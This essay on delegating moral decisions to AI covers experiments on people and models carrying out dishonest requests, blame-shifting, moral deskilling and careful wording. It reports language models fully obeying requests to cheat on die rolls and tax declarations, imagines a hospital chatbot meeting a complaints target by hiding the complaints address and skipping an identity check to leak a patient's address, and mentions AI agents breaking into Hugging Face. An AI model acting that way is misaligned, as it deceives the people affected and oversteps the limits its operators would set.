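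The larger difference was that the models were more likely than people to carry out dishonest requests in full. When participants asked for maximum cheating on the die rolls, the people who received the request carried it out about 40% of the time, even though they earned more by obeying. Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98%. In the tax experiment, people and models declared the full income equally often, in 35% of cases. But the models declared nothing in 61% of cases and people in only 26%, because many people hid some of the income rather than all of it.

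These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each request reduced the cheating most, while general reminders about fairness did less. But a hospital can't write a ban for every misuse. An employee who objects to a dishonest instruction gives her manager a chance to reconsider. If the manager gives the job to a machine instead, she may have to raise the objection herself.

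If a manager tells a hospital's chatbot to reduce the number of complaints, it could do so by solving patients' problems or by not telling them where to complain. The manager would probably never write "do not tell patients how to complain", but her instruction allows it. Before setting a goal, she should list the ways a system could reach it and rule out those she would not order openly. Later, she should check how the number fell. She should also be free to leave the job with her staff. After both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of the participants who had written instructions said they would rather do it themselves in future.

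### Blaming the machine afterwards

If patients find out about the missing address, the manager may be tempted to say that the chatbot did it. It is unclear how often people make this excuse sincerely, or how often others accept it. Köbis and colleagues found that people ask for more cheating when they can be vague about it. They also asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern in the answers, so their experiments don't show that people feel less responsible afterwards.

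In an experiment that the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher reported in 2012, a participant could choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, or hand the choice to someone else. The people affected could then punish either of them. Handing over the choice shifted punishment to the person who made it, and the hope of avoiding punishment was a strong reason for handing it over. But the substitute was a human being, who could reasonably be blamed.

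In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. If both had made mistakes, the machine's share of the blame fell. Awad and colleagues worried that the public would therefore underreact to faults in automated cars.

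So people do not automatically excuse a user because a machine was involved, and they may even blame only the user and overlook a fault in the machine. If a chatbot tells a nurse the wrong dose and she fails to notice, her colleagues might blame only her, and the fault in the chatbot could hurt the next patient. These experiments are old for this purpose, since few people in 2020 had held a long conversation with a machine. People might assign blame differently when the machine can apologise.

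A discontinuity thinker would treat "I only did what the chatbot told me" much like "I only followed orders". The nurse used her own judgement when she decided to rely on the answer. She may still have a good excuse, for example if the hospital had told her to trust the chatbot and given her no time to check. That would move some of the blame to the hospital's managers, but none to the chatbot. Whoever is to blame, she should report the error so someone can fix it.

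### Decisions to keep even from a true moral agent

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, argues that there would still be a case for keeping decisions in human hands if engineers built a machine that really was a moral agent. She again imagines machines that are moral agents without phenomenal consciousness. She thinks some decisions require more than moral agency, so we would sometimes have good reason to prefer a human being to such a machine, even though this might look like mere prejudice in favour of our own species.

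She points to two differences. She assumes that only conscious beings can be moral patients, so the machine would not be one, and we could not wrong it even though it could wrong us. It would also know what grief and guilt are without ever feeling them.

Semler's thesis works through several cases. In one of them Eleanor is a soldier at the front, and her commander has to decide whether to send her on an operation that could kill her. We are to suppose that a human commander and a machine would be equally competent and would consider the same facts. Semler still thinks that the commander should be human, for two reasons:

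1. **Relationships.** Members of a military unit depend on mutual trust and on a shared feeling of "being in it together". A machine that feels nothing cannot share it, and it has no welfare of its own at risk.
2. **Responsibility.** We expect a commander to feel the weight of the decision and to live with the consequences. If she sends Eleanor into a hopeless battle without reinforcements, it is not enough for someone to reprogram her, so to speak. She ought at least to feel bad about it.

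Semler contrasts this with a mechanic who has to decide whether to repair Mel's car ahead of others because Mel needs to get home to a sick cat. Mel is owed a fair hearing, and perhaps compensation if she doesn't get one. She doesn't need the mechanic to feel guilty, so a machine that was a moral agent would be enough.

The comparison is persuasive when the human and machine commanders are equally competent, but in practice they rarely would be. If machine commanders brought many more soldiers home, most soldiers would probably give up the fellow feeling. The argument from relationships is also weaker when the order comes from a general who has never met Eleanor. The argument from responsibility still applies to the general, who can lie awake over a decision about strangers.

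The philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess have argued that companies can have something that works like guilt. A company can accept that it was at fault, pay compensation and change the procedures that caused the harm. Semler agrees, and says the same would be true of her imagined machines. But she thinks that after an oil spill, for example, we also want somebody to feel terrible about it. People do seem to want this, but it is less obvious that anyone owes it to them once the company has compensated them and made another spill unlikely.

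In medicine, Semler suggests that such a machine could handle a single screening appointment, while a patient in long-term treatment might reasonably want a doctor who can care about them. Some patients would not mind either way, and Semler is open to taking their preferences into account.

Semler's reasons apply at least as strongly to existing systems, which she does not consider moral agents. She argues that when an employer lets such a system decide whom to dismiss, what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. Fabiana, an employee who loses her job unfairly, can complain about the people who set the system up, but nobody wronged her in making the decision itself. Semler would allow this kind of delegation when little is at stake for the person affected and the user does not give up the difficult decisions that shape people as moral agents. Fabiana might also prefer to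 have a machine decide, but she has to make that choice herself, not her employer.

Under these conditions the hospital could let its chatbot arrange appointments, even though that sometimes involves deciding who should be seen first. It should not let the chatbot decide whether to withdraw a patient's treatment. A possible exception is what the philosopher John Danaher calls tragic choices, in which some wrong remains whichever option is chosen. Semler accepts that handing such a choice to a machine may occasionally spare the person who would otherwise have to make it. But the patient has even more at stake in such a choice, so her permission seems to matter more than the doctor's relief.

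### Keeping in practice

Semler's worry about giving up difficult decisions resembles what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Vallor thinks people become good at moral judgement by practising it repeatedly in suitable conditions. They have to learn to notice what matters in a situation, and they can't do this just by following rules. If a machine takes over these judgements, people may lose the skill and the motivation to use it.

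*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) compares this with navigation, citing evidence that people who constantly rely on satellite maps get worse at finding their own way. That loss may be acceptable if people use the time saved to learn something more useful. Vallor argues that no other gain could make up for losing the ability to act justly and compassionately without help, because that ability is valuable in itself.

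Not everyone worries that relying on machines will weaken people's moral skills. In the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Poulsen recalls that Socrates expected writing to ruin people's memories, and says nobody has shown that he was right. Poulsen adds that people will always get moral practice from dealing with one another. Neely points out that she does not leave all her arithmetic to a calculator, and doubts that people will hand over all their moral decisions to machines.

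These are good replies to the fear that people will forget how to be moral altogether. But a skill can fade in one part of life while people keep practising others. A receptionist who has spent five years passing on a chatbot's refusals may still be a thoughtful friend and parent, but she might miss the fear in a caller's voice when the system breaks down. The evidence about maps makes this plausible, though it doesn't show how quickly moral skills fade or how easily people recover them.

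On Fossa's account of heteronomy, unexamined obedience is a failing in people but not in machines. A nurse who repeats whatever a chatbot recommends is therefore neglecting part of her job, even though the chatbot is working as intended.

Landes and colleagues think machines could also make people better, depending on how the machines advise them. They distinguish learning by deference from learning by inspiration. Suppose Sonja and Rahij are thinking of going for a walk when Rahij notices rain. He can tell Sonja that it is raining, and she can take his word for it. Or he can point at the window, so that she sees the rain herself. She ends up with the same belief either way, but in the second case it doesn't depend on whether Rahij is trustworthy.

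For this reason, they say, a source can inspire someone without knowing anything. In another of their examples, Rahij, who hasn't read Sonja's new paper, jokes that she has made a mess of the statistics in it. The joke makes her think back and find a real mistake. A machine could help people in the same way even if it had no beliefs and understood nothing, which suits the discontinuity approach.

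Landes and colleagues define moral improvement as requiring better motives as well as better conduct. Someone who follows an adviser's instructions may do the right thing all year and still be no better at it when the adviser is unavailable. Landes and colleagues therefore recommend artificial moral advisers that ask questions, as Socrates did. If a patient has refused his medicine, an adviser built as an authority might tell the nurse to inform his family. A Socratic adviser might ask the nurse whether the patient has said whom he wants informed, and whether he understood what the medicine was for. The nurse would then have to find out and decide what to do.

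A Socratic adviser is a sensible design for training and for decisions that can wait. It is less useful when a nurse urgently needs to know whether two drugs are safe together, and Landes and colleagues accept that deference lets us learn things we have no time or expertise to check. Its questions can also steer people. An adviser that always asks about the family's feelings and never about the patient's wishes would push nurses towards telling the family, perhaps without their noticing. The case for Socratic advisers is mainly philosophical, but researchers could test it by giving some nurses a questioning adviser and others a directive one for several months, then taking both away and comparing how the nurses handle new cases.

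Many people already rate AI moral advice above that of human experts, so users will be strongly tempted to defer to it. As a simple precaution, they can write down their own view before they ask the machine. They will then notice when its answer has changed their minds, and can check whether it gave them a reason.

### Choosing words for machines

A user who has to explain a decision also has to describe what the machine did, and ordinary language makes this harder than it looks. Fossa explains the difficulty using his distinction between carrying out values and setting them. Our moral vocabulary developed to describe people, who do both. We have no separate words for machines that only carry out values, so we use the human ones, which imply that the machine sets values too.

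His main example is "autonomous", an engineer's technical term that listeners may take in its moral sense. Verbs can mislead too. Freire and colleagues give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", where the grammar presents ChatGPT as a speaker who means what it says.

Users can often avoid the problem by describing what happened in a little more detail:

| Common wording | What it may suggest | More accurate wording |
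|---|---|---|
| "The taxi is autonomous." | It chooses its own aims. | "The taxi drives to the passenger's address without a driver." |
| "The chatbot decided not to help her." | It considered her case and can answer for the result. | "The chatbot withheld the address because her answers failed the identity check." |
| "The model wants to please people." | It has wishes. | "Its developers trained it on people's ratings, and it often agrees with users who are wrong." |
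| "The program says he is a fraudster." | Someone has accused him and can defend the accusation. | "The program gave him a high fraud score, which nobody has checked yet." |

The longer versions are also more useful, because readers can see from each one what to look into next. Fossa's own replacement for "artificial moral agent" is less successful. In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, he proposes "morally sensitive autonomous executers of functions", which is too awkward for most people to use in speech and keeps the word "autonomous".

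Wording that is too careful to avoid human vocabulary can hide what a capable system does. When hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, "unexpected network activity" would have been nearly useless as a warning, because people who defend against such systems need to know that the agents were pursuing a goal through many steps. Someone who thinks of an LLM as a tool like a hammer may also not expect that, when given a vague instruction to reduce complaints, it could find a dishonest method that nobody mentioned.

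Freire and colleagues offer "agentic tool" as a compromise term for a system that can pursue goals with some independence, while its objectives and the limits on its use still come from people. People can use it to say that the system can act in the weaker sense, without implying that it has human motives or moral responsibility. The term fits less well when a system starts to pursue an objective that nobody gave it, since that objective no longer comes from people in any simple way.

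Users don't need a perfect noun for a system if they choose their verbs well. Verbs such as "search", "send", "delete" and "copy" can describe what it did without qualification. Verbs such as "want", "feel" and "regret" make claims about its inner life, which need separate evidence. "Plan" and "try" are in between, and are reasonable when they help people predict what the system will do next. A good incident report at the hospital might read: "The manager told the chatbot to shorten calls. It began to skip the identity check, which nobody had told it to do, and gave a patient's address to a stranger. The manager had not asked how it was shortening the calls."
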